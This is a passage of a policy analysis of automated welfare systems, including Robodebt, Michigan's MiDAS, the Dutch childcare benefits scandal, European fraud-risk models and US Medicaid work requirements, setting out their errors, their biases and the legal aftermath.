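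Action on personal responsibility was also slow. In a sealed chapter of her report, Holmes referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. In June 2024 the commission declined to investigate, essentially because it thought an investigation would add nothing of public value. *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (Robertson, 2025) examined that refusal, and an investigation began in April 2025.

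The investigation ended on 11 March 2026 with findings of serious corrupt conduct against two of the six. Besides Wilson, the investigators named Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, who had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the 2015 Cabinet proposal. The investigators did not refer either person to prosecutors, because admissions made to the inquiry cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial and the other evidence was insufficient.

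The anti-corruption investigators cleared the other four, including Morrison. Holmes had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask an obvious question. The investigators blamed his departments for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading. Morrison (2026) took this as vindication in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*. It does clear him of corruption, but a minister can fail to ask the right question without being corrupt. The government has since released the sealed chapter, and the attorney-general has told parliament that all the investigations are over.

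### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The US state of Michigan used software to accuse people of fraud, whereas Robodebt dealt with alleged overpayments. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS compared benefit claims with employers' records to find conflicts.

*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a 2019 federal appeals ruling, summarises the plaintiffs' account of what happened next. When the records conflicted, the system sent claimants a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. It often went to an online account that they had stopped checking once they were back in work. If they missed the ten-day deadline or gave an answer that the programmed rules did not accept, the system issued a finding of fraud without requiring staff to review the case. MiDAS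 also spread people's earnings evenly over a calendar quarter, the same mistake as in Australia but on a smaller scale.

A fraud finding cost far more than an ordinary overpayment because Michigan law at the time added a penalty of up to four times the sum. A disputed US$1,000 could become US$5,000 plus interest. The agency collected by seizing wages and tax refunds, and some people learned of the accusation only when the money was taken.

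The state later reviewed 22,427 findings that the system had made without human involvement and found no fraud in about 93% of them. The rate of false accusations was lower where staff had taken some part, though still high. Some of the people wrongly accused had probably been overpaid through an honest mistake, so the share who owed nothing was probably below 93%.

Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, reports about 40,000 automatic fraud findings and describes appeals in those years as practically out of reach. He also notes that the agency presented the growth of its penalty fund as an achievement, which gave managers little reason to ask why it was growing so fast.

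Michigan settled one federal lawsuit in 2017 and changed its law that year. Claimants had filed another case, *Bauserman*, in 2015, and the courts spent years deciding whether they had sued in time and whether they could seek money from the state. Michigan's Supreme Court decided in 2022 that they could seek money for breaches of the state constitution, and in 2024 a court approved a US$20 million settlement. Dedyaev contrasts the single administrative decision that began the automatic findings with the nine years it took to undo them. He thinks welfare software in general drifts towards control, and the case for that is stronger in Michigan than in some of the other places he studied.

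### Disputes over the formula itself

In Australia and Michigan, law and fact determined the correct answer, and the software got it wrong. Some formulas are harder to judge because people disagree about what the right answer is.

Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled and elderly people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state replaced their judgment with a formula that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and gave each group a set number of hours. Some people with severe disabilities lost much of their care. One woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. Lawyers suing over the cuts discovered that the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes wrongly. State courts eventually struck the formula down because the state had adopted it without proper public notice.

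Fixing the coding mistakes would not settle whether 32 hours was enough for this woman. The formula's defenders argued that a common scale was fairer because nurses had treated similar people differently. But a scale can treat everyone alike and still give them all too few hours, and nurses could no longer add hours when someone had a bad month.

Jordan's Takaful programme, which gives cash to poor families with support from the World Bank, uses 57 indicators of wealth to rank households. Human Rights Watch criticised the choice of indicators in a 2023 report. Owning a car less than five years old was enough to exclude a family, even one that needed the car to reach work or fetch water. Higher electricity use made a household look richer, although poor families often have old appliances and badly insulated homes. The formula also counted only Jordanian citizens as members of a household,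 so a family with a foreign parent appeared smaller, and therefore less needy, than it was. The ranking would matter less if everybody who qualified received cash. With a fixed budget, moving one family up the list moves another down, so choosing the weights is a political decision, even though it looks technical.

### Whether these were failures of AI

The systems in these cases applied formulas and prewritten rules, although journalists and researchers often present them as warnings about artificial intelligence. *Crude and cruel*, an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, draws that lesson from Robodebt, and Dedyaev includes MiDAS in a comparison of AI systems, but both are misleading about the technology. Robodebt's central step was a division followed by a subtraction. MiDAS drew on a wider range of records, but its automatic fraud findings came from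 deadlines and rules that people had written in advance. Arkansas and Jordan used formulas that someone could in principle work through on paper, given the weights.

Several Australian officials understood the limits of income averaging well enough to keep it out of a Cabinet paper. Officials also hid legal advice and misled the Ombudsman. RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* quotes the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina, who blames people's failure to understand what the software could do. That explanation is more accurate than blaming the software, but it understates the officials' responsibility.

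Automation allowed the department to wrongly accuse far more people. Averaging income by hand would have been just as wrong, but staff handling cases one at a time could not have sent out 20,000 notices a week, and some of them would have phoned the employer.

Robodebt lacked data on when people earned their income, and a more sophisticated model would not have fixed that. A yearly total of A$26,000 could come from steady work or from ten good fortnights followed by sixteen bad ones, and no model can determine which from the total alone. A statistical model trained on old case files could make things worse, because it would treat thousands of false debts as real and learn to flag people with irregular work. Better data solves the problem. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office each time they pay staff, so officials can compare a claim with what the person received at the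 time.

Robodebt's simplicity also helped its opponents. A law professor could explain the flaw in an article, and a tribunal member could quickly check it against the statute. A risk score would have given them far less to dispute. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies tell people in plain language when they use automated decisions, give them a clear way to seek review, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also proposed a body with the power to audit such systems. The government accepted the recommendations at least in principle, but in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions.

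Current AI could do the checking that the Australian department dropped. A language model can read a payslip, draft a request to an employer and identify when a claimant's job ended, all at low cost. An agency could use it to check every suspected debt before contacting the claimant. The agency could also use the same model to write a million persuasive demands and reject badly written replies. The second use is more tempting for an agency that keeps whatever it collects and faces no penalty for its mistakes, as Michigan's did for years. Requiring the state to prove a debt before collecting it would weaken that incentive, whatever software the agency used.

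## Scoring claimants for fraud

A fraud model is harder to check than Robodebt's arithmetic because nobody writes its rule. Developers collect the files and outcomes of past investigations, then run software to find which details about the claimants tended to go with a wrong claim. The model uses those details to give each new claimant a risk score.

### How past suspicion becomes future suspicion

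Each old file gives the developers inputs and a label. The inputs are facts the agency held before it investigated, such as the claimant's age, rent, household and missed appointments. The label is what the investigator decided, usually "wrong" or "correct". In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the software gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights until the numbers fit the labels as closely as possible. Newer methods combine hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the mistakes of the trees before it.

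The files cover only people whom somebody chose to investigate. Suppose a city's northern and southern districts each have 10,000 claims, of which 200 are wrong. Officials distrust the north, so they check 2,000 claims there and only 500 in the south, picked at random within each district. They find 40 wrong claims in the north and 10 in the south. If the developers treat every unchecked claim as correct, the north appears to have four times the south's error rate. The model will then direct more inspections there, and next year's files will contain even more northern cases.

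The developers can avoid this mistake by training only on claims that officials checked. In both districts 2% of those were wrong, so the model would treat the districts alike. But this works only because the officials picked the claims at random. Real investigations mostly follow tip-offs and hunches, so the files reflect what made officials suspicious as well as what claimants did wrong. Another weakness is that the label "wrong" often covers both a forged payslip and a misread form.

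Developers can delete nationality from the data and still produce a score that depends on it. Language test results, years at an address and the number of adults sharing a flat all differ on average between migrants and other residents. If officials used to investigate migrants more, the software will give more weight to these inputs, which then act as proxies for nationality. Household type can similarly act as a proxy for sex, because most single parents are women.

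Poverty can raise a claimant's fraud score even when the data is perfect. A pensioner with one fixed payment has almost nothing to misreport, whereas a parent on four benefits with changing shifts has to report something most weeks and will sometimes get it wrong. An accurate model will therefore give the parent a higher score, and she will face more checks however honest she is.

### What a flag is worth

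Suppose an agency scores 100,000 claims, of which 2% are wrong. Its model flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 9,800 | 11,400 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 88,200 | 88,600 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 1,600 of the 11,400 flags are right, which is about 14%. The model catches most of the wrong claims, but there are so many more correct claims that a tenth of them outnumbers four-fifths of the wrong ones. In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong claims that the model flags and *f* the share of correct claims that it flags:

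share of flags that are right = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

An agency could truthfully advertise this model as 90% accurate, since it sorts 89,800 of the 100,000 claims correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate. An official who picked claims at random would find one wrong claim in every 50, while one who checked the claims flagged by the model would find one in every seven. That is a large improvement for choosing which claims to check, but a flag is very weak evidence against any one person.

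The harm therefore depends on what follows a flag. If an official compares the claim with payslip data that the agency already holds, most of the 9,800 people will never know they were flagged. If the agency demands documents within ten days, some of them will miss the deadline and lose money they are entitled to. If it suspends every flagged payment for four weeks, at €250 a week, it will withhold €9.8 million from people whose claims are correct. The exercise would uncover €2.4 million in wrong payments if the average wrong claim had cost €1,500.

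The 10% false positive rate is also an average. Suppose that 10,000 of the claimants belong to a minority whose claims are wrong as often as everyone else's, but that the model flags 30% of the minority's correct claims and about 8% of other people's. The overall figures would be the same, but the minority, a tenth of the claimants, would account for 30% of the false positives.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used an algorithm to tell councils which housing benefit claims to review. The department's pilot had suggested that most of the algorithm's flags would be right. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, obtained the results in 2024, and the Guardian reported that about two-thirds of the claims flagged as high risk over three years were legitimate. More than 200,000 people had their claims reviewed unnecessarily.

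### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials imposed the harshest consequences on flagged claimants. The Dutch childcare allowance covers between a third and 96% of the cost of care, with the lowest earners getting the highest share. The tax office paid the allowance in advance and checked it later. In 2013 the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed that a gang had been bringing people from Bulgaria to register briefly at Dutch addresses and claim other allowances. About 800 people had taken some €4 million this way since 2007. Parliament demanded tougher controls, and the tax office set up a team to find childcare agencies that helped parents cheat.

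The Dutch tax authority also began scoring applications with what it called a risk classification model. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that officials trained the model on past applications they had judged correct or incorrect, and that it kept adjusting itself as new results came in. The highest-scoring applications went to a member of staff, who received no explanation for the scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The newspaper Trouw reported later that year that low income also raised the score.

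The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the benefits department had used nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way. Until 2018 the department also kept records of the second nationality of some 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted years earlier. The authority later fined the tax office €2.75 million, and fined it again over a separate blacklist of more than 270,000 people whom officials had suspected of fraud, often on thin evidence. Staff consulted the list when they handled later applications, so an old suspicion could affect how a person was treated even without a scoring model.

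Once officials suspected a family, they could stop the allowance and demand proof for past years. The anti-fraud team assumed, without figures to support it, that 80% of the parents linked to a suspect agency were cheating. It called this the 80–20 principle. In April 2014 officials classed 317 clients of one childminding agency in Eindhoven as fraudsters, although visits to its childminders had turned up no evidence. Almost all of the 317 had dual nationality. Officials passed only about 200 of the people they had labelled as fraudsters to prosecutors, who obtained 15 convictions and eight settlements.

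Parents also lost a whole year's allowance over small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of their own share of the cost, because the tax office read the law as all or nothing. Suppose a year of care cost €12,000 and the allowance covered €10,800 of it. A mother who owed the other €1,200 and could prove paying only €1,000 had to return all €10,800. The poorest parents, who received the largest allowances, had the most to repay. If officials also judged the mistake deliberate or grossly negligent, they refused the usual payment plan, under which they wrote off any debt left after two years.

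The Council of State, the highest administrative court, approved this reading for years and reversed itself only in October 2019, when it held that officials could weigh whether a demand was proportionate. The tax office had received several warnings by then. The National Ombudsman had criticised the handling of the Eindhoven case in August 2017. That same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, had advised it to stop fighting such parents in court, but her superiors didn't change the policy. RTL Nieuws and Trouw brought the affair to public attention in September 2018.

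In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee found that the government had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it also blamed the courts and parliament itself. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before an election. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won that election and stayed in office until 2024. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case, partly because the state's immunity covers officials who carry out its policy.

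The affair was only partly an AI scandal, though people often cite it as the classic one. The model chose some of the families for checks, but the official tallies of victims don't separate them from the families that the anti-fraud team picked by hand. The demands were severe because of the statute and the way officials and judges interpreted it. If the law had required the mother in the example to repay €200, the same model would probably still have led to discrimination, but far fewer households would have been ruined.

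No investigation has found that officials chose families for their political views, but the affair made people afraid of the state. When a group of parents filed criminal complaints against ministers in February 2021, their lawyer, Vasco Groeneveld, said many others were unwilling to join because they feared the government would use it against them.

### Compensation in 2026

About 26,000 parents were wrongly accused, according to early estimates. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had registered for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). Each victim receives 25% of the amount officials wrongly denied or reclaimed, plus €500 for every half-year the trouble lasted, with a minimum of €30,000. The average award was about €40,400.

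The whole operation had cost the state about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, of which a little over €1.7 billion was this basic compensation. Much of the rest went on debt relief, support and administration. These figures come from the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), which records answers to parliament from the state secretary, Sandra Palmen, the lawyer whose warning the tax office had ignored. The checking has been slow and often wrong. Officials rejected 14,805 parents at the first stage and later recognised them as victims. Judges have set the compensation agency a deadline for deciding a case 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines, nearly four in five.

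Some parents may have received compensation without being victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people close to the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings and that real victims waited longer as a result. Palmen called the account incorrect and incomplete in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The dispute is about parents who lost the allowance because they had supposedly not answered a letter. Old postal records can confirm that the tax office sent its standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. Palmen refused to reassess everybody because parents had been promised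 they could keep the money.

The number of victims is close to 44,000 if Palmen is right, but it could be nearer the first estimate if NRC is right. The tax office, whose officials once treated gaps in parents' records as proof of fraud, cannot determine from its own records which is correct.

Parents who lost more than the basic award covers can claim for further damage, and more than 20,000 had done so by June 2026. Most of them have chosen to tell their story to a foundation, SGH, even though the ministry's online desk makes an offer in about a month, a third of the time SGH takes. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH settles around 300 claims a month and needs to reach at least 675. Parents can also ask for an individual calculation of their losses, but on that route they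 must again prove that the allowance affair caused the loss.

The children's cases are further behind. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had at some point removed more than 2,000 children of victims from their homes, but its comparison with similar families showed no sign that the debts had caused more removals. In September 2026 the government said it would not reassess all the removal files for now, although it had promised to. Parents and children reacted angrily in EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). On 25 November the district court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of one victim. The following week, members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

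### Rotterdam's model and Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Dutch cities run their own social assistance, and Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 recipients for fraud risk every year from 2017 to 2021. Unusually, outsiders could test the model, because reporters from WIRED and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the software and training data for *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The city had trained the model on the results of 12,707 past investigations, using 315 inputs. These included caseworkers' personal impressions of claimants, such as comments on their appearance.

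The reporters changed one detail of a claimant at a time and recorded how the score changed. It rose for women, parents, younger people and those who spoke poor Dutch. A young single mother who struggled with Dutch would therefore start with a high score before the city knew anything about her honesty. The model separated wrong claims from correct ones only somewhat better than chance. The experiment did not measure how many flagged people had done nothing wrong.

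Rotterdam's audit office warned in 2021 that inputs such as language could bias the results, and the city stopped using the model that year. City officials told the reporters that a person had always made the final decision. In 2020, a Dutch court had stopped SyRI, a national scoring system, on human rights grounds.

Amsterdam tried to build a model that would avoid these faults. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), reported for MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw, describes the project. The city cut the inputs to 15 and left out gender, nationality and age. It chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each input adds to a score, hired consultants to examine it, and consulted a council of benefit recipients, which opposed the idea.

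The first version, trained on about 3,400 past investigations, still wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. Developers reweighted the data, making some past cases count for more and others for less, until the two groups were wrongly flagged at similar rates. In 2023 the city tested the corrected model for three months on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding incorrect applications. It also now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than migrants, and women more often than men.

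Amsterdam ended the project that November, after spending around €500,000. It went back to relying on caseworkers, whose choices had also shown biases. Reweighting had corrected the pattern in the old files, but the people who applied during the pilot differed from the people in those files.

Even with perfect data, the city would have had to choose between definitions of fairness. If the model from the table flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones in each of two groups, honest people face the same risk in both. But if 2% of claims are wrong in one group and 4% in the other, 14% of the flags will be right in the first and 25% in the second. To make the flags equally reliable, the city would have to flag a larger share of honest people in one group than in the other.

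### Sweden, France and Denmark

In 2013, Sweden's social insurance agency began scoring parents who claimed a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. Its investigators could look through the social media accounts of people it flagged and interview their neighbours. In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of about 6,000 claims from 2017, using data that the agency's inspectorate had collected. The agency had picked roughly 1,000 of these claims at random and the rest by score. The random group made a fair comparison possible because no model had selected the people in it.

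The reporters found that the model disproportionately picked women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree, and that it wrongly flagged these groups more often. The inspectorate had already concluded in 2018 that the system did not treat people equally. The agency disputed that analysis, said its system followed Swedish law, and refused to publish details that might help people evade it. The Swedish privacy authority opened an inspection in June 2025. The agency took the model out of use during the inspection, and the authority closed the case in November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful.

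France's family benefits fund, the CNAF, scores around 13 million households every month. In 2023 La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained and published the code of two older versions of the model. The model was a logistic regression with about 40 inputs. The score rose for people who had low incomes, were out of work, lived in poor districts or spent much of their income on rent. It also rose for people who combined work with a disability allowance, which is difficult to calculate.

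The CNAF built its model on some 7,000 randomly chosen households, which largely avoided the problem of the distrusted district. The model still gave poor families higher risk scores, for the same reason as the parent on four benefits. The fund replied that it was looking for wrong payments of every kind, did not use nationality, and left decisions to its inspectors. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the model was inaccurate, but not to the complaint that poor families undergo most of the home inspections. Fifteen organisations took the fund to France's highest administrative court in October 2024.

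Denmark's payment authority, Udbetaling Danmark, has used up to 60 models, according to Amnesty's *Coded Injustice* (2024). Amnesty obtained partial access to four. One, Really Single, uses signs of unusual living arrangements to look for people who claim as single parents or pensioners while living with a partner. Such arrangements can include several generations sharing a home, which is more common among migrants, and couples living apart because of a disability. Another, Model Abroad, scores people on their ties to countries outside the European Economic Area to find those who may have left Denmark while still drawing benefits.

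The Danish authority rejected Amnesty's conclusions, saying that it had a legal basis for using the data and that staff investigate each case before changing a payment. Amnesty could not test the models on real claimants as the reporters had done in Rotterdam, so its evidence is limited to the models' inputs and its interviews. Ties to foreign countries are at least relevant to whether somebody has moved abroad, unlike a caseworker's opinion of a claimant's appearance, but using them still exposes migrants to checks that other Danes rarely face.

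### The case for fraud control

Governments lose substantial sums to wrong claims. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimated that it overpaid £9.5 billion in 2024–25, about 3.3% of benefit spending. It attributed about £6.5 billion of this to fraud and the rest to mistakes by claimants and its own staff. In October 2026 the government put fraud at 2.2% of spending, down from a peak of 3.0% in 2021–22, and said it aimed to save £14.6 billion by 2030–31 from its work on fraud, error and debt. The figures are from *Social Security Benefits* (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026), a written question from the Conservative MP Ben Spencer answered by the minister Lilian Greenwood.

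An agency cannot examine every claim closely, and any way of choosing which ones to check harms some people. In the example with the table, random checks would disturb 49 honest people for every wrong claim found, while checks guided by the model would disturb about six. Caseworkers choosing by instinct would have prejudices too, and nobody could test their judgment by changing one input at a time, as is possible with a model. A government that lets obvious fraud continue may also lose public support for the benefits themselves. The Bulgarian fraud in the Netherlands involved only €4 million but did great political damage.

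The argument for scoring is stronger where wrong claims are common. Close to 10% of the money Britain spent on Universal Credit in 2024–25 was overpaid. The share of claims that were wrong may differ, but if it were also one in ten, 47% of the example model's flags would be right instead of 14%. This supports using a score to decide which files a person should read first, provided that the claimant keeps her money in the meantime. It doesn't justify stopping a payment because of a score.

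That is close to how the department has described the model it was testing on Universal Credit claims in November 2026. The model picks claims for a Targeted Case Review, in which staff check whether a claim is accurate. IBTimes UK reports that researchers have warned it could put some groups at a disadvantage. In October, Spencer asked how many claims such models had sent for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by characteristics such as race and disability. Greenwood gave no rates for any group and replied that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Her answer is compatible with the test because a review of accuracy is not formally a fraud investigation.

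In 2024 the department released an internal assessment of another model, used to detect fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. The assessment found significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Officials said they had no immediate concern about unfair treatment because a person always made the decision.

The department could test the new model at modest cost, because its statisticians already check a random sample of claims each year to produce the official estimates of fraud and error. If staff reviewed some randomly chosen claims alongside those the model picked, without knowing which were which, the department could publish how often each kind of review found a mistake and how often the model wrongly flagged people in each group. Sweden's inspectorate had a comparison of this kind for 2017, but the public learned the result only after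 reporters obtained the data.

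## Monitoring conduct, cutting payments and restricting spending

The fraud models in the Netherlands and France estimated whether a claim was wrong. Under a conduct condition, a claimant must submit new evidence every fortnight or month for as long as she needs the money, and the software can stop her payments each time.

### How software checks conduct

An agency sets an obligation, such as 80 hours of work a month, and a deadline for proof. The claimant may have to supply the proof herself by logging in to a portal, entering her hours and uploading payslips. Otherwise the agency can use data matching to look for proof in employers' payroll reports, college enrolment lists or medical claims, and a claimant whose records match need not do anything. But employers often report late, and payroll reports don't include cash work such as cleaning houses.

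Much depends on how the software treats missing data. An empty field may mean that the claimant did no work, that her employer files once a quarter, or that she forgot her password, and the programmer has to choose one response for all of these. If the software stops the payment, every gap in the data counts against the claimant. The alternative is to keep paying until a member of staff has asked why the field is empty, which takes up the agency's time.

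Some agencies add a point for each missed obligation and impose a sanction when the points reach a set total. This allows a few lapses, but a heavy penalty can be based on a series of small entries that nobody examined closely when they were made.

### Arkansas in 2018

In June 2018 Arkansas introduced a work requirement for Medicaid, and it became the first American state to cut people off for not meeting one. The requirement applied first to adults aged 30 to 49 in the part of the programme that covers people on low incomes who do not qualify through disability or pregnancy. They had to spend 80 hours a month working, studying, volunteering or looking for a job. The state used its own records to excuse most of them from reporting. The rest had to report every month on a website that closed at nine each night, and they could not report by phone until December. Anyone who missed three months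 in a calendar year lost cover until the following January.

Just over 18,000 people had lost cover by the end of the year, roughly a quarter of those the rule applied to. A federal judge stopped the programme in March 2019. New Hampshire introduced a similar rule but suspended it before removing anyone. In PBS's *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test*, the Harvard health economist Benjamin Sommers says tens of thousands of people in the two states lost cover or were about to.

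Sommers and colleagues published the main study of Arkansas in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. They surveyed almost 6,000 adults on low incomes by phone, in 2016 and again in late 2018, in Arkansas and three other southern states. Because the rule applied to only one age group, they could make two comparisons at once:

effect = (change for Arkansans aged 30–49 − change for other Arkansans) − (the same difference in the other states)

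The first subtraction removes changes that affected everyone in Arkansas, such as a factory closing. The second removes changes that affected people in their thirties and forties everywhere. The share of Arkansans aged 30 to 49 without insurance rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. After both subtractions, the estimated effect of the rule was an increase of about seven percentage points. The researchers found no significant change in employment, hours worked or volunteering.

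More than 95% of the people the rule was aimed at already met it or should have been exempt, and a third had never heard of it. The survey relied on self-reports, and its margins of error were too wide to rule out a small gain in employment. But a second round, 18 months after the rule began, found no gain either. By then the court's ruling had restored most people's coverage, and half of those who had lost it reported serious trouble with medical debt.

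### The federal requirement

Congress made a version of the Arkansas rule national in 2025. Adults aged 19 to 64 in the same part of Medicaid must show 80 hours a month of work, study or community service, according to *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary by CMS, the federal agency that runs the programme. Earning $580 a month, equal to 80 hours at the federal minimum wage, also counts, so someone on $14.50 an hour qualifies with 40 hours. Parents of children under 14, pregnant women, people too ill to work and several other groups are exempt. If the state can't confirm that a person complies or is exempt, it must give her 30 days to prove it before refusing or ending her cover. About 20 million people are in this part of Medicaid.

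States are trying to settle as many cases as they can from data. *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready* (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of the 43 states (including Washington, DC) that have to apply the rule. Twenty-five planned to use the Work Number, a payroll database run by the credit agency Equifax, and 32 planned to search Medicaid claims for signs that a person is too ill to work. Nebraska's index of the relevant diagnosis and procedure codes is nearly 300 pages long, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A few states will ask people for permission to check their bank accounts or gig-platform earnings. Six states planned to use AI to process documents, improve data matching and support staff.

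State officials told the researchers that matching might settle the cases of 60% to 80% of current enrollees. New applicants who have not been on Medicaid are harder to check because they have no claims to search. Federal rules allow states to accept a person's own word that they are sick for the first year, but Fortune's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026) reports that at least six states want documents immediately. A person in one of these states may need a doctor to prove that she is too ill to work, but be unable to see one without insurance.

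Nebraska started its Medicaid work requirement early, in May 2026 for applicants and July for people already enrolled. KFF Health News' *Trump's Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay* gives the state's forecast that the rule would cover about 70,000 people and that 72% of them would not have to do anything. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) reports that at least 1,090 people had lost or been refused cover by September, and that 92% of those who lost it at renewal had failed to send information the state asked for. Another 4,434 applicants were turned away for "any other reason", a category the state has not explained. The matching did work for many people. Of the 2,449 whom the state renewed because they met the requirement, 97% had high enough earnings.

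NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) describes Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old in Omaha who had just learned he had kidney cancer. A hospital told him that he was no longer insured and that it would cancel his appointments unless he paid. When he rang the state's call centre, it told him he hadn't met the work requirement. Claims data is a poor guide to a recent diagnosis because an illness shows up in it only as hospitals send in their bills.

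The federal deadline for Medicaid work requirements in all states was 1 January 2027. *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* (Landi, 2026) reported that on 13 November the administration offered states a six-month grace period. States have until 11 December to decide whether to take it. Those that do must still check everybody but need not remove anyone before July. *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (ABC News, 2026) reported that about a dozen states had said they would use the extra time and that Iowa had declined it. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the requirement.

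### People who did not comply and people who could not prove it

A work requirement removes some people for not completing the required hours, as legislators intended, and wrongly removes others who completed them or were exempt but could not prove it.

Nebraska's 92% may include people who threw the letter away because they knew they weren't working, since the state would record them as having failed to provide information. The figure is therefore not the share of people wrongly removed, though it is often read that way. *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026) is right that paperwork is the immediate cause, but only a survey that asks people whether they worked, like the one in Arkansas, can distinguish those wrongly removed from those who weren't working.

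People removed wrongly could still easily outnumber those removed lawfully. If databases clear 72% of Nebraska's 70,000, the other 19,600 people have to send proof. Suppose 16,000 of them comply or are exempt and the other 3,600 do neither. If a quarter of the 16,000 miss the deadline or send the wrong document, 4,000 people lose cover wrongly and 3,600 lose it as the law intends. More than half of the removals would then be wrongful, even though three-quarters of the 16,000 kept their cover.

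Congress widened the work rules for food stamps in the same law, and the results suggest how much administration can matter. ABC News reports that the number of recipients fell by 14% between June 2025 and August 2026, faster than official forecasters expected. In Arizona it fell by about half, which officials there blamed on their own difficulty carrying out the new rules. Supporters expect the Medicaid requirement to save the federal government around $300 billion over ten years, and ending people's coverage by mistake also reduces spending.

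### Australia's demerit points

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, in force since 2018, is the most elaborate points system of this kind. Unemployed people must agree to a plan, apply for jobs and attend appointments, mostly under the supervision of private companies. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) sets out the steps. Each failure without a valid reason earns a demerit. After the third, the company interviews the person. After the fifth, Services Australia, the payments agency, assesses whether she can meet the requirements. If officials decide she can, she enters the Penalty Zone, where the first failure costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, and she has to wait four weeks and apply again. She leaves the zone after three months without a failure.

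Until April 2022 the law required officials to cut or cancel a payment if they found no reasonable excuse for a third failure. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", and officials also had to consider whether cancelling was appropriate, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up in the afternoon. Nobody changed the software, so it still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, and officials did not consider whether cancelling was appropriate.

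The Ombudsman found that these 985 cancellations, which affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, were unlawful. The employment department's policy staff thought its lawyers knew how the software worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the new wording. A person took part in every decision, so a rule requiring human involvement would not have prevented the cancellations unless it also specified which question that person had to answer.

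InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that the department had draft advice about the legal risk in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until July. The Ombudsman thought the department had chosen to let job seekers carry the risk. The Robodebt inquiry had reported less than a year before the draft advice.

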